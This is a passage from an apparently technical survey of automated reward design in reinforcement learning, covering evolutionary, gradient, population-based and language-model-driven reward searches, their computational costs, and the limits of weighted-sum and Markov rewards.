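Height solves this problem because it is graded. An agent that reaches 0.6 metres scores higher than one that reaches 0.4, so the search can try more weights like those that produced the higher score. The designer also doesn't have to decide how much effort or impact should count against height.

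The yes-or-no measure had worked for the office robot because that task includes many easier cases. Some goals are close to the robot with nothing in the way, and even a poor agent reaches a few of them. Averaging the results over many starting points and goals gives a success rate, which can be 0.2 for one agent and 0.3 for another. The humanoid starts every episode in almost the same position on the ground, so an agent that cannot stand up fails nearly every time. Whether a measure is sparse in practice therefore depends on both its formula and the range of situations in which agents are tested.

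### Standing up and falling down

A graded measure can guide a search to behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. When Faust and colleagues used height as the fitness measure, no agent stood up fully. The best SAC agent rose to a crouch, just above kneeling, and stayed there. When they used the standard return instead, AutoRL with SAC produced the only agent that stood up fully, but it kept falling over and standing up again.

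The agent achieved a higher standard return than the one with tuned settings, which rose to a steady crouch. This is possible because the standard reward credits the torso's current height at every step, and a fall neither ends the episode nor takes away the reward already earned. The penalty for effort is also small, at most about 0.27 per step, compared with the constant bonus of 1.

Suppose an agent spends half its time standing at 1.4 metres and half lying at 0.2 metres. Its average height is 0.8 metres, which is more than the 0.75 metres of an agent that crouches the whole time. The real agent also spends time getting up and falling, but enough time at full height still makes up for the falls. Neither agent completes the task, which is to stand up and stay standing.

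More computation would not have corrected this, because the search was maximising the measure it was given. New weights might not have corrected it either, since the search would discard weights that produced a steadier but lower-scoring agent, and none of the four terms rewards steadiness directly. The fitness measure would have to change, for example by scoring each episode on the lowest height in its second half. In the example, the crouching agent would score 0.75, the falling one 0.2, and an agent that stood up and stayed up 1.4. This measure is still graded, so it could guide a search from sitting to kneeling to standing. But a designer would probably think of it only after seeing an agent fall over repeatedly, and Faust and colleagues discovered the loop by watching videos of the trained agents.

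## What the search costs and how the cost can be cut

A designer who changed the fitness measure after watching the humanoid fall over would probably have to repeat most of the search, because the old measure had guided the choice of weights. With AutoRL, that could mean training another 1,000 agents. The computation in a search is the product of three numbers:

total steps = candidates × training runs per candidate × steps per run

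Each training run trains one agent in one environment with one random seed. A search that tests each candidate in four environments with three seeds therefore needs 12 runs per candidate. The table applies the formula to several earlier experiments, including one of the rankings by Booth and colleagues. For AutoRL, it uses the maximum of 1,000 agents and the run lengths that Faust and colleagues give.

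| Experiment | Candidates | Runs per candidate | Steps per run | Total steps (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry-Thirsty, exhaustive search | 3,240 | 1 | 75,000 | 243 million |
| Boxes, constant condition | 54,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 540 million |
| CartPole, evolved programs | 7,500 | 1 | 100,000 | 750 million |
| AutoRL with SAC | 1,000 | 1 | 2 million | 2 billion |
| AutoRL with PPO, Ant or Walker | 1,000 | 1 | 19.8 million | 19.8 billion |
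| Hungry-Thirsty, one ranking by Booth and colleagues | 5,196 | 10 | 400,000 | 20.8 billion |
| AutoRL with PPO, Humanoid | 1,000 | 1 | 158.4 million | 158.4 billion |

The first two totals are minimums because they include only one sampled environment and one learner setting per candidate. Testing every Hungry-Thirsty candidate in all 12 arrangements of food and water, with three learning rates and three exploration rates, would take 26 billion steps.

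The PPO total for Humanoid, on the other hand, is probably too high. PPO collects 240 episodes per round in this task, and the published figure of 158.4 million steps equals exactly 660 rounds at 1,000 steps per episode. It therefore seems to have been calculated as if every episode ran to its full length, but an episode ends early when the humanoid falls.

Steps also differ in how much computation they need. A step in a grid world takes a few table look-ups, whereas a step in a physics simulator requires calculating the forces on a whole body and running a neural network. The 20.8 billion grid steps may well have needed less computation than AutoRL's 2 billion steps with SAC.

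Parallel workers shorten the search but don't reduce the total amount of training. AutoRL trains up to 100 agents at a time, so 1,000 agents take about ten times as long as one. The bandit can learn only from agents that have finished. With 1,000 workers, the search would take no longer than a single run, but it would have to choose all the weights at random. In an evolutionary search, each generation needs the scores of the one before, so even with 500 workers, the CartPole search would have to wait for 15 training runs in a row.

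### Why shorter and fewer runs are risky

A search that tests fewer candidates can miss a narrow range of good values, such as the one for the thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty, and running each candidate fewer times makes its score noisier.

Shortening the training runs can change which candidate the search selects. In Sorg's fishing experiment, a search that stopped every run at 20,000 steps to save computation would have chosen a reward that punishes eating fish, even for an agent with a lifetime of 50,000 steps. Faust and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem, in which some agents that AutoRL trained on Ant, Humanoid Standup and Humanoid learned more slowly than the baselines and reached their best performance only very late in training.

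### Following the gradient

Sorg criticised evolutionary searches for using a separate agent lifetime to score each reward and for ignoring what the designer knows about the agent. Gradient methods use that knowledge instead of changing the reward at random.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, did this within a single lifetime. Their method, PGRD, works for agents that use a model to plan a few steps ahead, like the bird in the three-by-three grid. The reward is a weighted sum of terms, and the agent usually picks the action that begins the plan with the highest expected reward. It is easy to calculate how a weight affects a plan's value. If the weight rises by a small amount, the value rises by that amount times the expected discounted total of the corresponding term over the plan.

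Suppose the bird is equally likely to go left or right. The best plan on the left would collect 1.8 units of the term for long-neglected actions, and the best plan on the right 0.6. The left plan is above the average of 1.2, so a higher weight on this term makes going left more likely. If the bird goes left and soon eats a worm, PGRD raises the weight in proportion to 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. If it goes right and soon eats, PGRD lowers the weight by the same amount. After every step, PGRD updates a running total of these differences, in which older ones count less, and when the designer's score rises, it adjusts all the weights together.

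PGRD improved the bird's intake within 5,000 steps at every planning depth too shallow to reach the next worm. The earlier experiment with the bird took 10,000 steps to score a single pair of numbers. PGRD's extra computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of weights, and Sorg reports that the method can handle thousands of reward terms.

The figure of 5,000 steps doesn't include the work of tuning PGRD. For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues first tried a range of learning rates and six values for how quickly the record fades. The method also depends on where it starts. When the bird's model lacked the walls between the corridors, starting from the plain worm reward led to such poor exploration that they had to start from random weights near zero instead. Learning then took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. PGRD also stops at a local optimum, so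 there may be a better reward that it doesn't find.

Dabney and Barto's gradient search also took far fewer steps than the exhaustive search. In Hungry-Thirsty, it used about 100 lifetimes of about 70,000 steps each. That is about 7 million steps, or about 3% of the minimum for the exhaustive search. In Boxes, it used 30 lifetimes of 10,000 steps each. The resulting reward earned a total fitness of 13,833 in their tests, slightly more than the 13,374 of the best reward from the exhaustive search, which had taken at least 1,800 times as many steps.

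That reward gave less even results, however, with fast learning in some layouts and poor learning in others. The fitness measure allowed this because it counted only total food. Dabney and Barto also found that the calculated changes tended to become either enormous or vanishingly small, a known problem when a calculation works backwards through thousands of steps. They saw more false peaks as the tasks became harder.

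Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, avoided the long backward calculation by looking at only one update of the agent. Their method, LIRPG, gives the agent the task reward plus an added reward from a second neural network. It alternates between two changes:

1. θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the total reward with respect to θ)
2. η′ = η + β × (effect of θ′ on the task reward) × (effect of η on θ′)

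θ stands for the parameters of the policy and η for those of the added reward, while α and β set the size of their updates. In a shooting game, a slightly higher added reward for firing makes the agent fire more often after its next update. If firing more often raises the game score, both factors in the second line are positive, and LIRPG raises that reward further. The second line would normally require a new episode with the updated policy, but Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and correct for the difference between the two policies.

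LIRPG was tested on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game, and on several MuJoCo tasks. It did better than the same learner without the added reward on most of these games and tasks. It was also compared with a constant bonus for staying alive, because that is a much simpler way to help an agent.

For the Atari games, Zheng and colleagues tried six weights for the added reward and four values of another setting, and plotted the best results. If all 24 combinations had five full runs, the search took 6 billion steps per game. The comparison agent used standard settings and needed 250 million steps, so some of the reported improvement may come from picking the best of 24 combinations. Their method, LIRPG, evaluates a reward by its effect on the next update, so it may undervalue a reward that helps only after thousands of updates.

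All these methods need access to the learner's internals. LIRPG works only with agents that update their policy by gradient. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) makes its rule work with any agent by replacing the real learner with a simplified one in the calculation. However, the rule then follows the simplified learner's gradient, which may point in a different direction.

Using a gradient method also requires a reward function that changes smoothly with its numerical parameters. Such a method could tune the constants in an evolved program, but it could not change addition to multiplication or add a new input, because there are no intermediate programs between the old and new versions.

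### Changing rewards during one long run

Population-based training keeps the evolutionary search but doesn't train every agent from scratch. Many agents train in parallel, each with its own reward and settings. The method periodically compares them, replaces weak agents with copies of better ones, and alters the rewards or settings. Training then continues from the copied networks.

If 30 agents train for 100 million steps each and the method revises their rewards every 2 million steps, the whole search takes 3 billion steps. An ordinary evolutionary search with 30 candidates and 50 generations would take 150 billion, because it would train a new agent for the full 100 million steps for each candidate in every generation.

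The best-known example is *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg and colleagues, 2018), in which agents played Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena using only the pixels on the screen and the game's points. Because the reward for winning is rare and comes late, each agent also had its own internal reward for events such as capturing a flag. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the inner loop maximised the internal reward, while the outer loop used population-based training to adapt the rewards and settings. In a tournament, the trained agents won more often than strong human players.

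The result shows that the method can produce good players, but not that their final rewards are good to learn from. An agent's score depends partly on what its network learned from earlier rewards or inherited from another agent, so a useless reward can survive in a skilled agent, as may have happened with the PixelCopter reward that was always zero. The comparisons also favour rewards that bring quick gains, because an agent that falls behind may be replaced before a slower reward improves its play.

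This may not matter to a designer who only wants a good policy. A sequence of rewards could work better than any single one, such as by encouraging exploration first and winning later. But a designer who wants to reuse the reward has to train new agents with it from scratch, which requires some of the full training runs that the method had avoided.

### Stopping weak candidates early

A search can also keep a separate agent for each reward and stop training the ones that do badly. Training 16 candidates for 16 million steps each takes 256 million steps. A search could instead train all of them for 1 million steps, continue with the best eight up to 2 million, the best four up to 4 million, the best two up to 8 million, and only the best one up to 16 million. This takes 48 million steps, less than a fifth as many.

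A fixed schedule like this cannot bring back a candidate it has dropped. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a more flexible rule. It starts with a set of candidate rewards and a new policy for each, then repeatedly picks one candidate, trains its policy a little further and measures the policy with the designer's own score. A candidate that has fallen behind keeps its policy and can resume training later. Each policy learns from only one reward, unlike in population-based training, so its score is evidence about that reward.

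The main version of ORSO chooses the next candidate by balancing total regret across candidates. A candidate's total regret is the gap between its policy's performance and the best achievable performance, added up over its rounds of training. If one candidate falls short by 0.1 per round and another by 0.5, the search keeps their totals equal by giving the first five rounds for every round of the second. The best achievable performance is unknown in practice, so the algorithm has to estimate these gaps as it runs.

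Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to turning objects in a robot hand. They compared it with the selection method of Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the candidate rewards and an agent trains fully with each. With the same number of environment steps, ORSO found rewards that performed 56% better on average. It matched rewards written by experts while using up to eight times less computation. The experts' rewards had an advantage because the PPO settings came from earlier work that had chosen them to suit those rewards.

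The saving in computation depends on early performance being a useful guide to final performance, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it can be misleading. They note that a greedy rule works well when the early leader is also the final winner, but can otherwise settle on a reward whose agent soon stops improving. A rule that explores more reduces this risk but needs more computation.

Their mathematical guarantee holds only if this problem does not arise. It assumes that one candidate's accumulated score is at least as high as every other candidate's whenever they have had the same amount of training. The best reward can therefore start slowly only if no other reward starts faster. Sorg's fishing reward would break this assumption, because an agent still learning to fish eats less than one that settles for worms.

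### Cheap tests before full training

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by using proxy evaluations, which are low-compute estimates of how well a reward would do in full training. The method is designed for a robot that has to cross a 12-by-12-metre area with up to 20 simulated people, who avoid each other but not the robot. A language model writes the candidate rewards as short Python programs, and carries out mutation by rewriting one program and crossover by merging two.

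The search has three stages, with eight candidates in each:

| Stage | How it tests a candidate | Rounds | Training steps (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ranks stored trajectories | 10 | 0 |
| II | Trains a small policy for 8,000 steps | 16 | about 1 million |
| III | Trains a full policy for 10 million steps | 3 | 240 million |

Stage I uses 100 recorded scenes, each with ten possible robot paths. At every moment of a scene, a fixed rule ranks the paths by success, then progress, then collisions. A second ranking orders them by the total candidate reward each has collected so far. The candidate's score is the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which ranges from −1 to 1. For example, if two rankings of four paths differ only in the order of the last two, their correlation is 0.8.

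This takes only minutes of ordinary processor time per generation, and it can catch serious errors like the one in the starting reward that Zhao and colleagues print. Besides a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions, that reward adds twice the difference between the robot's earlier distance from its starting point and the length of its last move. This term doesn't include the goal's position, so a robot could earn a high reward by driving far away in any direction and then parking. If the stored paths include one like that, the reward ranks it too high and the correlation falls.

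But Stage I tests a reward only on recorded behaviour. If no recorded path goes in circles, a reward for going in circles can still get a perfect score. The test also doesn't check whether an agent can learn from a reward. Rewards score well when they rank behaviour as the designer does, so Sorg's punishment for eating fish would have failed even for the short lifetimes in which that punishment was the best choice.

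Stage II trains a new small policy for each candidate in every round, and the language model revises the program using success rates, travel times and other measures. Stage III does the same with the full policy. All eight candidates reach the last stage, so EvoNav saves computation by postponing full training rather than by stopping weak candidates. Full training in all 29 rounds would have taken 2.32 billion steps, nearly ten times as many as EvoNav used.

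In the final comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the same network and training procedure for every reward. CARD, another system that uses a language model, compares trajectories to filter out poor candidates before training. In the harder setting, people varied in size and speed and could change their destination on the way:

| Reward | Success, varied people | Success, fixed people | Collisions, varied people | Time in people's predicted paths, varied people |
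|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.35% | 94.03% | 7.88% | 4.18% |
| Eureka | 86.71% | 92.71% | 10.03% | 7.26% |
| CARD | 91.35% | 94.33% | 6.12% | 7.20% |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 95.61% | 4.47% | 7.71% |

EvoNav had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions in both settings. However, its robot spent almost twice as much time in people's predicted paths as the robot with the hand-written reward, and almost three times as much when the people were fixed. Driving closer to people may partly explain why it reached its goal more often.

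Zhao and colleagues say a search takes 9.2 GPU hours with EvoNav and 36 with CARD, but give no figure for Eureka. It is unclear what the 9.2 hours include. Running 240 million steps in that time on one GPU would require more than 7,000 steps per second, which is very fast for a crowd simulation.

Most of the success came before Stage III, which used more than 99% of the training steps. With varied people, the Stage I reward gave a success rate of 90.11%, and Stage II raised it to 92.93%. Stage III added only 0.29 percentage points. It reduced collisions from 5.85% to 4.47%, but the share of episodes that ran out of time rose from 1.35% to 2.31%. These differences are small, and the success, collision and timeout rates for each of the first two stages add up to slightly more than 100%, so they contain some error.

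The figures suggest that tests that use little compute can lead to good rewards, but they don't show whether a candidate's rank in such a test predicts its rank after full training. The whole approach depends on this. Zhao and colleagues planned to check it using rank correlations between the stages and the share of top candidates that stay at the top, but they published neither. Instead, they show that the performance scores in the three stages have similar distributions, and they conclude that the early rankings predict the later ones.

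Similar distributions of success rates do not show that two stages rank candidates the same way. If four candidates have success rates of 90%, 91%, 92% and 93% in one stage and the same four rates in reverse order in the next, the distributions are identical but the correlation is −1. A direct test would score the same set of unchanged programs at every stage. It would also need more than eight candidates. Zhao and colleagues regard a correlation above 0.5 as a sign that the low-compute tests work, but two unrelated rankings of eight candidates reach 0.5 about one time in nine.

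## What a reward template fixes and what it rules out

A search also needs fewer training runs if a reward template limits the rewards it can choose from. But the search can then never find a reward with a different structure, even one that would work much better.

### Four kinds of structure

Most of the early searches used one of four reward structures:

| Structure | What the designer fixes | What the search sets | Early examples |
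|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | The event that counts as fitness | A number for that event and a number for everything else | Fitness-based rewards in Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes |
| Table | The features and their levels | A number for every combination | The winning rewards of 2009 |
| Weighted sum | The terms | A weight for each term | Sorg's bird, AutoRL |
| Program | The inputs, the operations and usually a size limit | The formula and its constants | Evolved programs in Hungry-Thirsty, MuJoCo and CartPole |

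A template with only two reward values leaves the least for the search to decide. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change the best policy. All two-value rewards that favour the fitness event therefore have the same best policy, and the choice of numbers can affect only how the agent learns it. The plain reward of Singh and colleagues, which did so badly in Hungry-Thirsty, is even more restricted because it fixes one of the two values at 0.

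A reward table gives every combination of features its own number, but the designer has to divide a measurement such as distance into levels. A weighted sum can use the distance directly, but each term has the same effect whatever the values of the others.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose a designer wants to give a robot a reward of 1 when it is holding a cup and standing at a table, and 0 otherwise. Let a be 1 if the robot has the cup and b be 1 if it is at the table. A weighted sum with a constant has the form

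r(a, b) = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b

The four possible rewards are r(0,0) = w₀, r(1,0) = w₀ + w₁, r(0,1) = w₀ + w₂ and r(1,1) = w₀ + w₁ + w₂. Whatever the weights, it follows that

r(1,1) = r(1,0) + r(0,1) − r(0,0)

The designer wants all three rewards on the right-hand side to be 0, but then r(1,1) must also be 0, so no search over the weights can produce the intended reward.

A search could still make the right combination the most rewarding. With w₀ = −1.5 and w₁ = w₂ = 1, the robot gets 0.5 for having the cup at the table, −0.5 for meeting only one condition and −1.5 for meeting neither. But this reward fails to separate some good behaviour from bad. One robot might spend half its time holding the cup elsewhere and half at the table without it. Another might spend half its time at the table with the cup and half elsewhere without it. The designer's reward would average 0 for the first robot and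 0.5 for the second. The weighted sum averages −0.5 for both, and any other weights would also give them equal averages.

Adding the product ab as a fourth term solves the problem, because ab is 1 only when both conditions hold. The search can then set the weight of ab to 1 and the other weights to 0. The weighted sum can now produce any four rewards, just like a table with four entries. However, the designer had to know that the cup and the table matter together, which was the difficult part of the design. Including every possible product as a precaution soon becomes impractical. Ten on-off features have 45 pairs, and a sum with a constant, the ten features and all their products has 1,024 weights, as many as the full table has entries.

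In AutoRL's office task, for example, the robot receives the same penalty for a collision at any speed. Searching over the weights cannot make the penalty larger for fast collisions than for slow ones unless the designer adds a term that combines collision and speed.

The importance of this limit depends on which situations the agent meets. The best reward from the 2009 Hungry-Thirsty search isn't a weighted sum. It assigns −0.01 to being only hungry, 1.0 to being only thirsty and 0.5 to being neither. A weighted sum with those values would assign −0.01 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.49 to being both, but the actual value is −0.05. Thirst lowers the reward of a hungry agent and raises the reward of one that has just eaten, whereas in a weighted sum it would have to change both rewards by the same amount.

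Yet the weighted sum 0.5 − 0.51 × hungry − 0.04 × thirsty matches three of the four values exactly. It differs only for an agent that is thirsty but not hungry, which gets 0.46 instead of 1.0. Singh and colleagues ignored the rows without hunger when they calculated the thirst penalty because those situations are rare. A template with three weights would therefore probably have worked about as well as the table, if the designer had thought to include thirst.

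### More freedom, more candidates

A table avoids the limit of a weighted sum, but it grows much faster as the designer adds features. The comparison below assumes that each number can take ten values. The last two rows add the agent's position in the 36 squares of the Hungry-Thirsty grid.

| Reward structure | Numbers to set | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | 2 | 100 |
| Weighted sum of hunger and thirst, with a constant | 3 | 1,000 |
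| Table over hunger and thirst | 4 | 10,000 |
| Weighted sum that also includes row and column | 5 | 100,000 |
| Table that also covers every square | 144 | 10¹⁴⁴ |

Adding position multiplies the number of possible weighted sums by 100 and the number of possible tables by 10¹⁴⁰. The number of weighted sums stays small because a weighted sum can only make the reward rise or fall steadily across the grid, so it could favour one corner but not all four at once.

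The number of possible programs has no limit, because programs can always get longer, but there are far fewer short programs than ways to fill in the large table. With four inputs, three operations and ten constants, each item in a program is one of 17, so there are about 119 billion sequences of nine items, the length of the invented Push program that reproduced the thirst penalty. Many of these sequences do the same thing, and many do nothing useful. The table can be filled in 10¹⁴⁴ ways, a vastly larger number, because a short program can only assign rewards to the 144 situations by a short rule. Genetic programming can therefore do without a template if a good reward has a short formula, but evolution has to build a long program piece by piece if the reward needs a different number for every square.

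An evolutionary search tests only a very small part of its space, so these totals aren't running times. But they are why a freer structure usually requires more tests or better guesses about what to test. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, searches over programs were flexible but needed many evaluations, while more structured methods depended on a family of rewards that someone had specified or on access to the learner's internals.

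The six systems compared in that paper seem to avoid this trade-off only in part. A language model writes each candidate as a Python function without a prescribed structure, and five of the six systems train only 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, whereas Gulčíková's evolutionary search for CartPole tested 7,500 programs. But the first round in effect chooses a template, which the remaining rounds tune. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that most of the Python functions are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. It suggests this as the likely reason additional rounds bring smaller and smaller gains.

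As further evidence, the paper uses the EPIC distance to measure how far each round's best reward is from the benchmark's own reward. This distance compares two reward functions after removing potential-based shaping and differences in scale. It is 0 for rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance was about 0.2 for three systems and 0.3 for a fourth. Five rounds of revision increased it slightly, by at most 0.06.

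The EPIC distances give little information about structure, because they compare the numbers that reward formulas produce instead of the formulas themselves. Two rewards can also be equally far from the benchmark's reward and still differ greatly from each other. Counting the terms that each round added or removed would be a more direct test. The distances do show that a good reward need not resemble the benchmark's, since they had almost no correlation with how well the trained agents performed.

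The paper also tests how best to divide 16 evaluations between rounds. On seven of the ten robot-arm tasks, the language model did about as well writing all 16 candidates at once as revising them over several rounds. On the other three, writing them all at once worked worst. Revision therefore seems to help mainly when a task is still hard after the first attempts, even if most revisions change only the coefficients.

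More freedom in the reward function's form also cannot make up for a poor fitness measure. Two of the paper's authors watched trained humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned similar rewards, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. If the benchmark's reward is the fitness measure, the search does not favor reward functions that teach ordinary walking, whatever their structure.

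### Whether early searches required templates

Early evolutionary search is often said to have been able only to fill in the numbers of a reward template. This is true by definition for weight tuning. AutoRL's search could not add a term, combine terms except by adding them, or let one term depend on another. Searches over tables could also only fill in numbers, but a table can represent any reward that depends only on its features.

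Neural networks also fit the definition, because the designer fixes their layout and evolution sets only the weights. But some layouts exclude far more than others. A network without a hidden layer is little more than a weighted sum of its inputs, whereas one with a large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of them. In the second case, the choice of inputs restricts the reward much more than the fixed layout does.

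Evolved programs rely on a template only in a loose sense. Niekum's programs had no fixed formula, although people chose the inputs and instructions. But any search needs inputs and a language for writing candidates. If these count as a template, a language model that writes rewards in Python also uses one, since its rewards can use only the variables the environment exposes.

Other researchers of the time also tried to leave more of the design to evolution. In a family of related tasks, a shaping function can carry knowledge from earlier tasks to new ones, but designers had always specified its representation in advance, separately from that of the agent's value estimates. Snel and Whiteson's 2010 paper, *Multi-Task Evolutionary Shaping Without Pre-Specified Representations*, presented two methods for evolving the shaping function without this step.

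Gulčíková's CartPole reward shows that evolution can make use of the additional freedom that programs allow. The formula, θ² − 2θω, contains the product of the pole's angle θ and the speed ω at which it turns. If the pole leans left instead of right and its motion is mirrored, both numbers change sign, and so does any weighted sum of them. Such a sum would therefore reward a pole recovering on one side and penalize one recovering on the other. The product θω stays the same because the two sign changes cancel. A search over weights could have found a similar reward only if a designer had included this product, or another term that treats both sides alike, from the start.

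### A trained proposer with fixed building blocks

Other researchers restrict the reward's structure on purpose. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, December 2025, revised October 2026) describes DERL, a system that builds rewards from a few fixed functions. Its agents are language models that learn to carry out household tasks in a text-based world, do school science experiments or solve maths problems.

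For each kind of task, the designer writes four of these functions, called primitives, that each score one aspect of the agent's behaviour. In the household tasks, g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The agent also labels each action, for example as planning or exploration, and a simple rule checks the label. The primitives g₂, g₃ and g₄ average the results of this check over the first, middle and last third of the episode.

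A smaller language model, the proposer, combines the primitives into a formula. It can use numbers, brackets, powers and the four basic operations of arithmetic, but it cannot invent a new primitive. One of its formulas was

g₁ + g₂ × (g₃ / 2) − g₄ / 3

An agent that completes the task and scores 0.5, 1 and 0 on the three parts of the episode gets a reward of 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25. Because the proposer can multiply terms, it can also reward two things only when they occur together. DERL therefore allows more reward functions than a weighted sum but fewer than a freely written program.

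Each step of the outer loop has four parts:

1. The proposer writes eight formulas.
2. DERL trains a separate agent with each formula.
3. It measures each agent's success rate on tasks that were not part of its training.
4. It adjusts the proposer so that formulas with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

DERL stores what it learns from earlier formulas in the proposer's parameters, rather than carrying a population of candidates from one generation to the next. The results of bad candidates therefore influence later proposals too.

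The size of each adjustment depends on how many standard deviations a formula's score is above or below the average of the eight. In the first step of one household search, the scores were 0, 0, 0.850, 0.879, 0.023, 0.885, 0 and 0.895. The four good formulas were about 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations above the average, and the four bad ones were about as far below it. The proposer therefore received a strong signal to avoid bad formulas but little information about which good one was best.

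By the fourth step, all eight formulas worked and the average score had risen from 0.44 to 0.87, while the best score had hardly changed, from 0.895 to 0.898. Most of the formulas were now weighted sums in which success counted most, so the proposer rarely used multiplication, although it was available. Cheng and colleagues regard long products as unstable because a single primitive close to zero makes the whole reward disappear, although the designer in the cup example wanted this effect.

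The search trained between 40 and 128 agents, depending on the task. For the household tasks, it trained 128 agents for 40 epochs each (an epoch is a fixed unit of training), which is as much training as 51 runs of the final agent. AutoRL used far more runs (1,000), but training a small control network takes much less computation per run than training a language model.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a version called DERL-full, which continues training from the best agent of the previous round. Its search takes about as much computation as eight full training runs. The table gives success rates in percent. In the columns for new task types, agents had to solve types of task they had not trained on.

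| Reward | Household, familiar | Science, familiar | Household, new objects | Science, new variants | Household, new task types | Science, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 21.1 | 71.1 | 13.7 | 29.7 | 10.9 |
| Average of the four primitives | 88.1 | 37.9 | 85.4 | 31.3 | 30.5 | 18.0 |
| RLVMR, designed by hand | 89.1 | 46.9 | 87.9 | 34.4 | 56.3 | 26.5 |
| DERL | 91.0 | 47.7 | 89.1 | 43.0 | 65.0 | 30.1 |
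| DERL-full | 91.8 | 98.2 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 76.4 | 31.3 |

Comparing the first, second and fourth rows separates the designer's contribution from that of the search. On familiar household tasks, DERL gained 14.4 percentage points over the reward for success alone, and averaging the designer's primitives gained 11.5. On new task types, averaging gained only 0.8 points and DERL gained 35.3, so how the primitives were combined mattered much more there. DERL's advantage over RLVMR is small on the familiar tasks and on the household tasks with new objects, and could be due to chance. It is clearer in the other three columns.

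DERL-full's success rates above 95% in two of the science columns are surprisingly high, given that it did hardly better than DERL on new task types. DERL-full uses a different reward in each round, so these results are not evidence that any one of its rewards would train a new agent well.

In the maths experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared the trained proposer with a random search that used the same starting proposer and the same number of training runs but never updated the proposer. The final agents solved 79.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, with DERL's reward, 76.5% with the best reward from the random search, and 75.8% with a reward only for correct answers. When GPT-4o, a much larger language model, wrote the formulas and received the scores from the previous step, the agents solved 77.2%.

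This comparison supports training the proposer, but it doesn't test whether fixed primitives help, because all the searches used them. A direct test would give the same proposer the same number of runs and let it write arbitrary code. Cheng and colleagues chose fixed primitives because arbitrary code makes the space of candidates unlimited and some programs fail to run. Even with the restriction, some early formulas failed because of unmatched brackets, so a model with only 0.5 billion parameters would probably struggle with arbitrary code.

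They also tested how much the results depend on the choice of primitives. In the maths task, one primitive checks whether the answer is correct. The others check whether it is in the required box, whether the text contains step markers such as "Step 1", and whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text. Removing any one of the last three reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. Reversing the sign of the box primitive, so that it penalised correct formatting, reduced accuracy to 77.8%. The proposer responded by giving that primitive a negative weight. All of these versions did better than rewarding correctness alone or averaging the original primitives.

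These tests show that DERL can cope with unhelpful primitives, but they don't show that it can work without important ones, because none of them removed the check for a correct answer. Reversing a primitive's sign also doesn't change which rewards the proposer can express, since it can subtract the reversed primitive wherever it would have added the original. If the template allowed only positive weights, the proposer couldn't correct a reversed sign.

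### Tasks beyond any reward on states and actions

The limits described so far come from the formula or the choice of inputs. There are also tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward can use the current state, the action and the next state in any way, but it cannot use earlier events. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that such tasks exist whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the histories that an agent might produce.

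*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, the shorter version of the paper, gives an example of an environment with two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. The task is to use a different action in each state, so the acceptable policies are "1 on the left, 2 on the right" and "2 on the left, 1 on the right". A reward expresses the task if both of these policies have the highest possible return and the other two policies have less.

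The proof is easy to follow if the environment simply alternates between the two states, whatever the agent does. Let L₁ and L₂ be the total discounted rewards for always using action 1 or action 2 on the left, and R₁ and R₂ the totals for the right. The returns of the four policies are:

| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on the left, 2 on the right | L₁ + R₂ | Yes |
| 2 on the left, 1 on the right | L₂ + R₁ | Yes |
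| 1 on both sides | L₁ + R₁ | No |
| 2 on both sides | L₂ + R₂ | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, the other two must have it as well, because otherwise their sum would be smaller. This is the same problem as with the cup and the table, but here it arises because an agent adds up its rewards over time. It remains even if the reward function is a complete table of rewards or a complicated program.

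Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is only the agent's position. Any of the four directions is acceptable as long as the agent keeps to it. No Markov reward can make exactly these four policies the best, because it can't depend on the agent's previous move. Adding that move to the state would solve the problem, since the reward could then be 1 for repeating it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) therefore treats the result as a restriction on rewards that use the same state space as the environment. As with the product ab, the designer has to know that the previous move needs to be added.

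Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient method that finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. The method requires a complete description of the environment and the task, which a designer seldom has for a robot. They applied it to random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable Markov reward, and the share of such tasks was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

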